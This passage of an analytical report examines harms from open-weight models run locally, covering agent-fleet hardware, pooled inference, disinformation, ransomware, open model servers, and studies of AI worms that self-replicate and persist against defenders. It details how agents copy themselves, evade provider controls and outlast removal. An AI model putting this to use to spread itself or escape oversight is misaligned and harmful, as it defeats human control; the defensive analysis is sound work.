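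Osman also forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one 32 GB card in roughly 18 months, by late 2027, and called this conservative. He relied partly on a study of 51 open models, which found that the parameters needed for a given level of ability halve about every three and a half months. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to 27 billion would take 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months, close to his estimate. However, the study tested models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, using questions and short programming exercises, so the trend may not hold for agents.

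CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. If Osman is right that a single card will reach that level in late 2027, the lag would be about two years, longer than the 6 to 12 months Epoch measured. If Epoch's range still held, a single card would reach that level by the end of 2026. The lag for a gaming card is therefore probably between seven months and two years, with the shorter figure for programming and the longer one for general ability.

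### How many agents one machine can serve

A machine can keep one copy of the weights in memory and use it for several agents, each with its own context. The number it can hold at once is roughly

agents = (memory − memory for the weights) ÷ memory for one agent's context.

At 4 bits, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 13.5 GB, which leaves 10.5 GB free on a 24 GB card. If each agent's context needs 5 GB, one card has room for two agents and eight cards have room for 16. Osman says that eight RTX 3090s can run roughly 15 agents in parallel on a model of this size. He doesn't give his settings, so the agreement may be partly luck.

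The agents also have to share the machine's speed, but some need very little of it. The invoice agent in the spare room writes an email and then waits days for a bookkeeper to answer, while the harness can store the conversation on disk. At the 58 tokens a second that todie measured, one gaming card can write 5 million tokens a day. If each email takes 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, that is about 2,500 emails a day, not counting the time the card spends taking in replies. If each firm needs five emails over two weeks, one home computer can keep about 7,000 frauds going at the same time, which would look like the work of thousands of agents.

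Running a large number of agents continuously takes far more hardware. Boldlygopod's newsletter imagined 100,000 copies of a rogue AI on local machines. At 15 agents for every eight RTX 3090s, 100,000 agents would need about 53,000 cards, and at 350 watts each the cards alone could draw almost 19 megawatts. Data-centre GPUs serve many more agents each. Mistral's suggested settings for running Small 4 on two GPUs allow up to 128 requests at once, so about 1,600 GPUs could accept requests from 100,000 agents. The real requirement would probably be higher, because 128 is a software limit and not a measured speed. A model of this size is also well short of the superintelligence the newsletter imagined.

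Kryś and colleagues are therefore right that a single operator who wants a huge fleet of strong agents needs a data centre, whose owner can stop him. He would also have to compete with paying customers for the hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

The argument is much weaker when the agents belong to many different people. If 100,000 people each run one agent on a computer they already own, they need no data centre, and together they have far more hardware than any one of them could buy. Those agents can still affect each other, as the agents on Moltbook do. An operator could also use other people's machines without their consent, and a computer worm has already run on a model that needs only one GPU. In both cases, a government would have trouble shutting down hardware spread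 over so many places, and the main thing the agents have in common may be their communication channel.

### Spreading one model over many home computers

People who can't afford a large machine could pool small ones. SwarmLLM lets each computer hold some of a model's layers (the stages that every token passes through), so that together they can run a model too large for any one of them. There is no central server, and a new installation joins a public network automatically. The program works with OpenClaw, so someone with a home computer might be able to use it to run an agent with a large model.

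Pooling solves the memory problem but makes the model considerably slower. The computers have to process each token in turn, and passing data between them takes time however fast they are. SwarmLLM's developers have run a model with 14 billion parameters on three machines on two continents. Data has to cross the ocean at least twice for every token, so if each crossing takes 50 milliseconds, the network can't generate more than 10 tokens a second for one user.

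Larger models need more hops. If home computers with 32 GB cards each hold 24 GB of Mistral Large 4's weights, the 610 GB file needs 26 computers. At 20 milliseconds per hop, each token takes at least half a second, so the earlier task's 300,000 tokens take 1.8 days instead of four hours. The delay matters less to an operator with many agents, because the computers can process different agents' tokens at the same time.

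Home computers also go offline. If each of the 26 machines has a 1% chance of doing so in any hour, the network will lose about 11 of them during the 1.8 days. The run can continue because SwarmLLM can switch to another computer holding the same layers, and its developers say that losing a machine mid-request now delays the request by seconds rather than minutes. This works only if enough people hold spare copies of each layer, which is harder to arrange for a large model.

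Existing networks of this kind seem to be small and immature. SwarmLLM's developers describe it as alpha (early test) software and tell newcomers that "the network grows one member at a time". Its default context of 8,192 tokens is too short for OpenClaw's opening prompt, though users can change it. Larger pools of home computers are possible in principle. Kryś and colleagues point to Folding@Home, a volunteer project that peaked at 280,000 GPUs, but warn that AI is a very different kind of work.

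Progress in training models over the internet doesn't remove the delay. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was trained on volunteers' and companies' GPUs in several places. The machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, since each could work on its own copy of the model in between. When a model is too large for any single machine, the machines sharing it have to communicate for every token it generates, so the methods that made training over slow connections practical don't carry over directly.

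A pool also changes who can stop an agent. SwarmLLM encrypts traffic between computers, and in its optional private arrangement no other machine sees the readable prompt or answer, so a volunteer can't tell whether his computer is helping a student or a fraudster. He can only leave the network. But an agent that needs a pooled model can't abandon the pool's protocol the way the invoice agent can go back to ordinary email, because it would lose its model. If such a network admitted only identified users and let the other computers refuse an expelled one, an expelled user's agent would lose its model as well as its ability to communicate. SwarmLLM, however, lets anyone join. An operator could also avoid an admission rule by setting up a private network, but he would have to supply all the machines himself or find people willing to lend him theirs.

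## Harms that small local models can already do

Toner fraud doesn't need a frontier model. If other serious harms don't either, the third premise of the argument against protocols, that local models are good enough to do the harms that matter, is already partly true. A harm counts here if it has happened in a study or a real incident with an open-weight model that runs on one GPU or less. High benchmark scores and attacks that relied on a closed model don't count.

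"One GPU" can mean very different machines. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 GB of memory when stored at 4 bits per weight, so many laptops can run it. A larger model may need an 80 GB data-centre GPU, which costs too much for most individuals but is common in companies and universities. A fraudster can run the small model at home but would usually have to rent or break into a machine to run the large one.

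### Mass posting and impersonation

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to the security company Recorded Future's report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Most pose as local news outlets in countries such as France, Germany and the United States. Others pose as political parties or fact-checkers, and one copied the French public broadcaster France Télévisions. Recorded Future thinks an American living in Moscow very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

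The operators probably generate their articles on their own servers, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 modified to remove its refusals. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. The American has spoken of using an "uncensored" Llama model, and a script visible in a television interview with him starts a program for running models locally. Some articles also contain stray model output with a stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023.

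The amount of harm the model did is harder to judge. Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories regularly reach the third and fourth levels, and have reached the fifth, on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread. But the stories that spread were mostly targeted fabrications, such as fake interviews with whistleblowers, which people prepared and friendly influencers shared. The model mainly rewrote real news articles to fill the sites. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only this filler. The small model helped the propagandists by making hundreds of fake newspapers look like working ones, but it probably had little to do with the stories that spread.

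Using a local model also caused problems for the operators. Removing a model's refusals can make it follow instructions less reliably, and some CopyCop pages went online with model output saying that the text to be rewritten was unclear. Such mistakes help investigators identify the sites.

No model provider could have stopped CopyCop, but its operators depend on domain names, web hosting and email accounts, which other companies could have cut off. Recorded Future traced the 35 American sites to a single address at the hosting company Akamai, which could have taken all of them offline at once. The operators have prepared for takedowns by putting copies of some French sites on one another's domains, so a host or registrar that removes one site may leave its copy running. The sites publish to human readers and the "reporters" don't exchange messages with other agents, so no agent protocol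 was involved and revoking an agent's identity would have had no effect.

### Fraud and phishing messages

The invoice agent has an easier writing job than CopyCop's model. A bill for toner is a few lines long, and the agent can send nearly the same bill to thousands of firms. A model that can rewrite a news article can almost certainly write such a bill. But this is an inference from one kind of writing to another, and we can't use it to estimate how many bookkeepers would pay.

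Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. A crude one is about as easy to write as the invoice. A message that mentions the victim's manager and current project requires research, so the agent has to use tools over several steps, which small models do less reliably.

Leading providers of closed models have reported criminal groups and states using their services for spam, phishing and disinformation, according to *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Those providers have fraud teams and limit how much each customer can send. A criminal who switches to a local model avoids both, which may help him more than the lower quality of the writing hurts him.

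A model can word every fake bill differently, which weakens filters that look for identical messages. But the email company can still block a sender whose address has a bad reputation, and the bank can still stop payments to an account that has drawn complaints. As with CopyCop, the messages go to people and don't travel over an agent protocol.

### Malware that calls a local model

In August 2025 the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its code during the attack. The code could list a victim's files, copy some of them to the attacker and encrypt them. With its weights stored at 4 bits each, the model takes about 10 GB of memory, so it fits on a gaming graphics card.

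Researchers built PromptLock for an academic study, according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*. iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware* reported that ESET saw signs it was a proof of concept or unfinished. PromptLock is evidence that a 20-billion-parameter model can write the working parts of ransomware, but not that criminals were doing this.

PromptLock also doesn't carry its own model, so it has to reach a computer that is running one. Few victims would have such a computer, since ordinary machines lack the resources, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker could instead connect the victim's network to a model server somewhere else. Defenders could then also block that connection, which would stop the malware from getting new code. The server's owner could turn it off too, but the owner may be the attacker, or someone who doesn't know that strangers are using the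 machine.

### Model servers left open to strangers

PromptLock reaches its model through Ollama, a free program for running models on your own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries.

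Far fewer servers are available at any one time than the scans found in total. The scans found 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 servers accounted for 76% of all sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 in a single day. A stranger looking for a free model therefore has roughly 20,000 servers to choose from.

Nearly half of the 175,108 open servers that SentinelLABS counted advertised models that can call tools. At least 201 ran with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, though the scans could read only some servers' instructions. The most common models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the model files use 4-bit compression. Such models can write spam, but many would do badly at long agent jobs. SentinelLABS lists spam, phishing and disinformation as possible uses, with the server's owner paying for the electricity, but it did not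 measure how many people misused the servers.

An agent that borrows one of these servers isn't a local agent, because its operator doesn't control the hardware. The server's owner can stop it by changing the setting back. The largest cloud companies host about a third of the servers and can disable a customer's machine. Another third are on home and telecom networks, where SentinelLABS says security teams often have no contract or legal authority to act. For 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, the scans couldn't classify the network.

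Shutting down one open server does little to stop the agent, which can move to another in seconds without opening an account. Requiring a password on every server is a better remedy. It would be an enforced stop, but the people who write and install server software would have to impose it, not the designers of agent protocols.

### A worm that needs no provider

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by patching the flaws those attacks used. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could plan a different attack for each machine without relying on any company's service. They withheld many details for safety, and the paper was still under peer review when they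 released it in June.

Researchers tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated smart devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, either a published software flaw that attackers have used or a common mistake such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine and ran for seven days without human help. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that, when compressed, fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

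| Stage | Average number of machines per run, out of 33 | Success rate of individual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 82% |
| Worm gained administrator's control | 23.1 | 44% |
| Worm left a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 88% |

The worm took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. The paper reports 73.8% of the network, but that is its share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

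Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded, but its copies kept trying. If every attempt had the same chance, the worm would take control of 82% of machines within three attempts and 94% within five. It reached only 70% in a week, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others. In two-thirds of the failed attempts, the model found the right weakness and chose a suitable approach but made errors in the code it wrote. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these errors. The small open-weight models of 2026 are already stronger programmers than those of 2025.

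Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up the advisories, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. A downloaded model's weights never change, but its operator isn't limited to old attacks if the harness can supply new information.

The test network had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no program watching for suspicious behaviour, and every machine could reach every other. In a real company, most machines would have been patched, and the worm would have had to search for the few that weren't. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiment is good evidence that a model on one GPU can find and use known weaknesses without help, but only weak evidence of how far such a worm would get in a defended company.

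The main runs also didn't test whether the worm could run entirely on machines it had compromised. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so the model ran on a shared pool outside the network. Each copy passed its requests back through its parent copies to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. The researchers separately tested whether the worm could set up its own model, using the five machines meant to have GPUs and giving it administrator access at the start. It set up the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers have shown the parts of a self-sustaining worm, but not all of them working together in one run.

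### What could have stopped the worm

No model provider could have stopped the worm, and Guan and colleagues call provider controls "structurally irrelevant". The worm is more vulnerable through its hardware, because a copy on a machine without a suitable GPU can't run the model and has to send every request to a machine that can. In the main runs, disconnecting the first machine would probably have left every copy without a model. A worm that had set up models on several captured GPUs could switch between them, so defenders would have to find all of those machines, though there would still be far fewer of them than infected machines.

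Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, which is probably more than most offices have. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough for this model, but these are mostly in data centres rather than ordinary offices. The number of GPUs also affects the worm's speed. Each run could make about ten model requests at a time, while a single A100, one of the two GPU types in the pool, handled about three. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and the researchers attribute this pace to the model's many calls. With one A100, it might have needed about 17 days.

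Patching would have closed some of the worm's routes, but it does not fix default passwords or services left open without a login, and patches often arrive late. Outside the laboratory, attackers used one of the three 2026 flaws within ten hours of its publication. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), a Live Science analysis, makes the same point in its headline, although not all the experts consulted thought the study was a reason to panic.

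Separating parts of the network is a more general defence, because it limits the worm whichever weakness it finds. If the owner had divided the 33 machines into three unconnected groups of 11, a worm that got into one group could have spread to at most ten more machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper, lists separation, patching, cutting off infected machines and revoking credentials as measures that still interrupt the worm's spread. The worm's copies shared stolen passwords, so revoking one could have closed several routes at once.

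The worm's copies communicated to divide up targets, share what they had learned and borrow each other's computing power. They used channels built into their own harness, so a stop added to a public agent protocol could not have reached them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also made their own channel.

A cancel message inside the worm would have been a poor safeguard, because the worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced all their containment controls from outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change them, and the controls held.

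### Smaller models and cheaper machines

A worm would be harder to stop if its model needed less powerful hardware, because more machines could run it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit Palisade Research tasked agents with breaking into a test server and installing a working copy of their own model there. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for a gaming card when compressed but ran on an 80 GB GPU in the test, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%). It refused in another 11 runs, but an operator can remove refusals.

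Small models are quickly getting better at copying themselves to other machines. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in all 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in succession, across machines in four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the researchers had supplied a suitable GPU at every stop.

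Defenders can look for the model being copied. At 16 bits, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B are 54 GB, which would take more than an hour to send at 100 megabits a second. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending its own copy. Hugging Face could refuse such a download if it recognised it, but the download would look much like the many legitimate ones. These agents didn't use an agent protocol to reach their targets either.

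Anthropic has tested much cheaper hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes an October 2026 study in which researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so the 300,000 tokens that a 300-step agent task might require would take about nine days.

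The researchers also tried to get models to spread across eight simulated Android devices without passwords. Only GLM-5.2 managed it, reaching all eight in four of five trials. It is far too large for one GPU, so this result doesn't meet the criterion. It also ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices rather than copying itself. Smaller models could set themselves up on most kinds of hardware but couldn't complete the whole sequence. The Toronto worm's model did better partly because its researchers had given it special tools for copying itself, because it kept making mistakes without them.

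Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks a small model may match GLM-5.2 before 2027, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. That is about a year earlier than Osman's forecast for a 32 GB graphics card. Even then, Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double over days, not minutes.

Ordinary malware called Kimwolf has already hijacked more than 2 million household devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes, and linked them into a network. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners can't patch many such devices and have to replace them. Anthropic says a worm spread over them couldn't be shut off from any central place. But boxes this weak can run a capable model only by pooling their computing power, which keeps them in constant contact. A home router that blocked such devices from contacting one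 another or unknown outside machines would cut them off from the shared model, even if nobody knew which box was infected.

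## Harms that need frontier capability, and when open models reach it

CopyCop's filler articles and the Toronto worm needed only a model that fits on one GPU. Other harms have so far needed much stronger models, so the capability lag of open-weight models gives people time to prepare. How much that time helps depends on whether the harm gets harder to carry out while open-weight models catch up.

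### Fixed and moving thresholds

A harm has a fixed threshold if the skill it takes stays the same. Fake toner invoices are an example, since a model that could write a convincing one in 2024 still can. A harm has a moving threshold if the attacker must beat people who keep improving their defences, often with the newest models. Breaking into a web browser is an example, because its maker keeps fixing its security flaws.

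If a closed model first reaches a fixed capability threshold at time t and open-weight models trail by L months, an open-weight model reaches it at about t + L. Defenders can use those L months to prepare. After that, the lag no longer helps them, however far ahead the closed models have moved, because anyone with the weights keeps the ability for good.

For a moving threshold, the lag between closed and open models can keep protecting people. If attack and defence draw on the same skill, which is a simplification, whoever has the newer model usually wins. Defenders then stay ahead of attackers who use open weights as long as they put new closed models to work in less time than the lag. If the lag stays at five months, a browser maker that adopts new closed models within a month stays at least four months ahead, while a small firm whose defences are a year old is seven months behind the attackers.

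The simplification understates how hard defence is, since defenders have to close every route and an attacker needs only one. It also assumes that defenders can use the best closed models. Hugging Face couldn't use them when it investigated the July break-in, and any attacker could have downloaded the open-weight model it used instead. More than 70 companies argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', according to CBS News.

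### Attacks on whole networks

No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On AISI's hardest narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. AISI counts these gains among the largest in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

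AISI reportedly found in a 13 May update that Mythos Preview finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. This figure is second-hand, from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, but it is consistent with later official results. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished the network, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

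We can use these dates to test the lag as a forecasting rule. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking. Adding that to April 2026 puts the first open-weight completion between August and November 2026.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in July, in one of ten attempts, within the usual limit of 100 million tokens. The two institutes tested the model before Moonshot released its weights. Moonshot published them by 27 July, as promised, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Less than four months after a closed model first finished the network, anyone with a large enough server could therefore run a model that had also done so.

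The rule was a little too slow, but it estimates when an open model will equal an older closed one, and Kimi K3 did not equal Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. A weaker model can still finish once in ten tries, as Kimi K3 did. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed over many attempts.

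A stricter threshold is finishing the network in most attempts. If Mythos Preview first did that in May, the same lag would put the first open-weight model to do so between September and December 2026, and the six to seven months that Barry measured for GLM-5.3 would put it in November or December. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

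Irregular's tests are indirect evidence on that harder version. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios and usually failed after the early stages. Kimi K3 was much better at keeping track of an attack and recovering from setbacks, and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios differed, but such a large gap suggests that GLM-5.3 is still far from reliable at long attacks. Irregular had seen closed models start to improve in the same way with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Pogorelec, which would put GLM-5.3 about eight months behind on this kind of work.

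### What an unreliable attacker can do

A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts is still dangerous if the failures go unnoticed. If that is Kimi K3's true success rate, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full run on the network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 runs would cost roughly $1,000. Kimi K3's price may differ, but the cost is unlikely to deter a criminal who expects a ransom.

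Retrying works on "The Last Ones" because the simulated network has no defenders to react. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 3% chance of alerting a defender who then cut the attacker off. An attempt would go unnoticed 38% of the time, so a model that succeeds in 10% of unopposed attempts would succeed in about 4%. With a 10% chance of an alert per step, about 3% of attempts would go unnoticed, and the success rate would fall to about 0.3%. These probabilities are illustrative. In a real company, an alert would also make later attempts harder, because the company would probably close the route the attacker had used.

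The capability a model needs to attack an unwatched network is therefore close to fixed, and open-weight models have reached it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The capability needed to attack a watched network depends on how good the people and software watching it are. Tests on the simulated network provide almost no evidence of what that level is now, for open or closed models.

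The comparison also overstates how useful the closed models are to criminals. To measure what those models could do, the institutes switched off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone without special access or a working jailbreak, Kimi K3 may have been the first model to offer this ability.

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It says the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified the results and that the new model still beat its predecessor. So Moonshot slowed the growth of this ability but didn't stop it, and someone with the weights might restore some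 of the lost ability by training the model further.

### New exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do something its owner doesn't allow. Open-weight models improved very quickly at writing exploits in the summer of 2026. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20.

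Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about a month after Kimi K3's came out. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to mean much. Anthropic's set-up probably differs from the institutes', so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Within Anthropic's tests, though, an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, near the early end of the range that the dating rule gives.

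*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more realistic test by Epoch AI. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its browser Firefox, the fix appears in the public source code before the updated version reaches users. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out what was wrong. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

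Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each release, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release date. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it was first told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then worked without further help. The goal was to build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened it.

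GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per release, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay some of that too. No provider's safeguards interfered, and Ament and colleagues say they behaved just as a real attacker would, except that they described the task as a security exercise.

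A similar effort against Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

### Why a months-long lag doesn't close the patch gap

Users are exposed from the moment an attacker finishes the exploit until they install the repair:

exposure = time until the user installs the repair − time to build the exploit.

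If a repair sits in public code for seven days before release and the exploit takes two days, a user who updates immediately is exposed for five days. If Mozilla published the same repair one day before release, that user would not be exposed, though anyone slow to update still would be. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the exploits took less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

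Newer defensive models do little about this part of the attack, because the attacker works from the repair, which Mozilla writes after it has found the flaw. Building an attack from a repair takes about the same skill from one year to the next, so the threshold is mostly fixed. Better bug-finding might even help attackers by producing more repairs, since each one is a clue to the flaw until it reaches users.

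Firefox's other protections stopped GLM-5.3 from reading the file with the published flaw alone. In its attacks on the most recent releases, it also used an unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed in the 27 October release. Anyone who wants to repeat the attack now has to find another flaw while Mozilla searches for the same ones, so the capability needed keeps changing.

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) adds that the models tried and failed to bypass some of the browser's layered defences. In one case, engineers had stopped fixing a family of flaws one at a time and had changed the design to block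 the whole family.

The outcome is mixed evidence for the value of a head start. For months, Mozilla had the best bug-finding model available and used it intensively, yet still left at least one flaw that a weaker model could find in the autumn. But GLM-5.3 needed that flaw because the ordinary defences held. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall, and six releases of one browser can't settle the question.

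Open-weight models may take somewhat longer to exploit programs with private source code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the Windows kernel, which is closed-source, and it built 8 complete exploits. It produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch hasn't tested whether an open-weight model can do this. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counting from Anthropic's June results, one would have this ability between October 2026 and January 2027.

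Older flaws take much less capability to exploit. Kumari reports that Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* concludes that attacks can now run "in a for loop", meaning a program can repeat them with almost no human involvement. That is plausible for computers that are behind on updates, but Epoch's failure against Chrome suggests this conclusion is premature for an up-to-date browser.

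### Biological weapons

Growing a virus doesn't get harder as AI models improve, so the capability threshold for this harm is mostly fixed. Society can raise it slightly by screening orders for genetic material or stockpiling vaccines, but these measures take years, so a lag of a few months between frontier and open models helps little.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. In this randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

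The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is consistent with anything from AI lowering a beginner's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

The main result rests on very few successes, about four people in one group and five in the other. The study would have needed around 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

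The trial also ran from June to August 2025, and people can now download models, including GLM-5.2, that are stronger in general than any the participants used. The trial is therefore weak evidence about those models and even weaker evidence about frontier models. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help.

Written tests can't show how much open-weight models would help someone do laboratory work. The models in the trial did well on written biology questions, but the people using them rarely completed the laboratory work. On written tests, open-weight models are close behind the frontier. CAISI measured 74.5% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and the two were within two points on another set of graduate-level science questions.

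In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so the answers may have been wrong. The result will still matter once open models reach the capability these harms require, since no company can ban the user of a local model.

The dating rule can't give a date for this harm, because no trial has shown that a closed model gives beginners enough help. If a trial does show this, the rule implies that people will be able to download a comparable model within several months, which is too little time to put most biological defences in place.

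### Expert-level persuasion

The capability needed to change somebody's mind is probably mostly fixed too. People don't get better at resisting persuasion with each new model, although rival campaigns may reach them with better arguments of their own.

Model size seems to matter less for persuasion than for hacking. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger. With such training, an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then a leading closed model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

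An operator could run a model of that size on a laptop, so this ability doesn't require a frontier model. However, the study measured the opinions of paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas a stranger online can ignore a message. It also didn't compare the models with professional persuaders, so it doesn't establish how capable a model has to be to match them. CopyCop's experience suggests that reaching an audience may be harder than writing for it.

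### Agents that maintain themselves against opposition

Qwen3.6-27B has already copied itself to undefended servers, but staying there while defenders try to remove it is harder. If each copy of an agent makes b new copies per day and defenders remove d copies per existing copy per day, the number of copies grows only while b is larger than d.

The Toronto worm spread from one machine to about half of a 33-machine network in five days, which gives a rough value for b of 0.56 a day. Defenders could have stopped that growth by removing each copy within about 1.8 days of its arrival, on average. A company whose staff watch its network might manage this, but the owner of a cheap TV box almost certainly won't, because he has no reason to check it.

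Better models raise b and better detection raises d, so the threshold moves wherever there is a defender. For unattended devices the threshold is nearly fixed, so a lag of months between frontier and open models protects them only until open models reach it.

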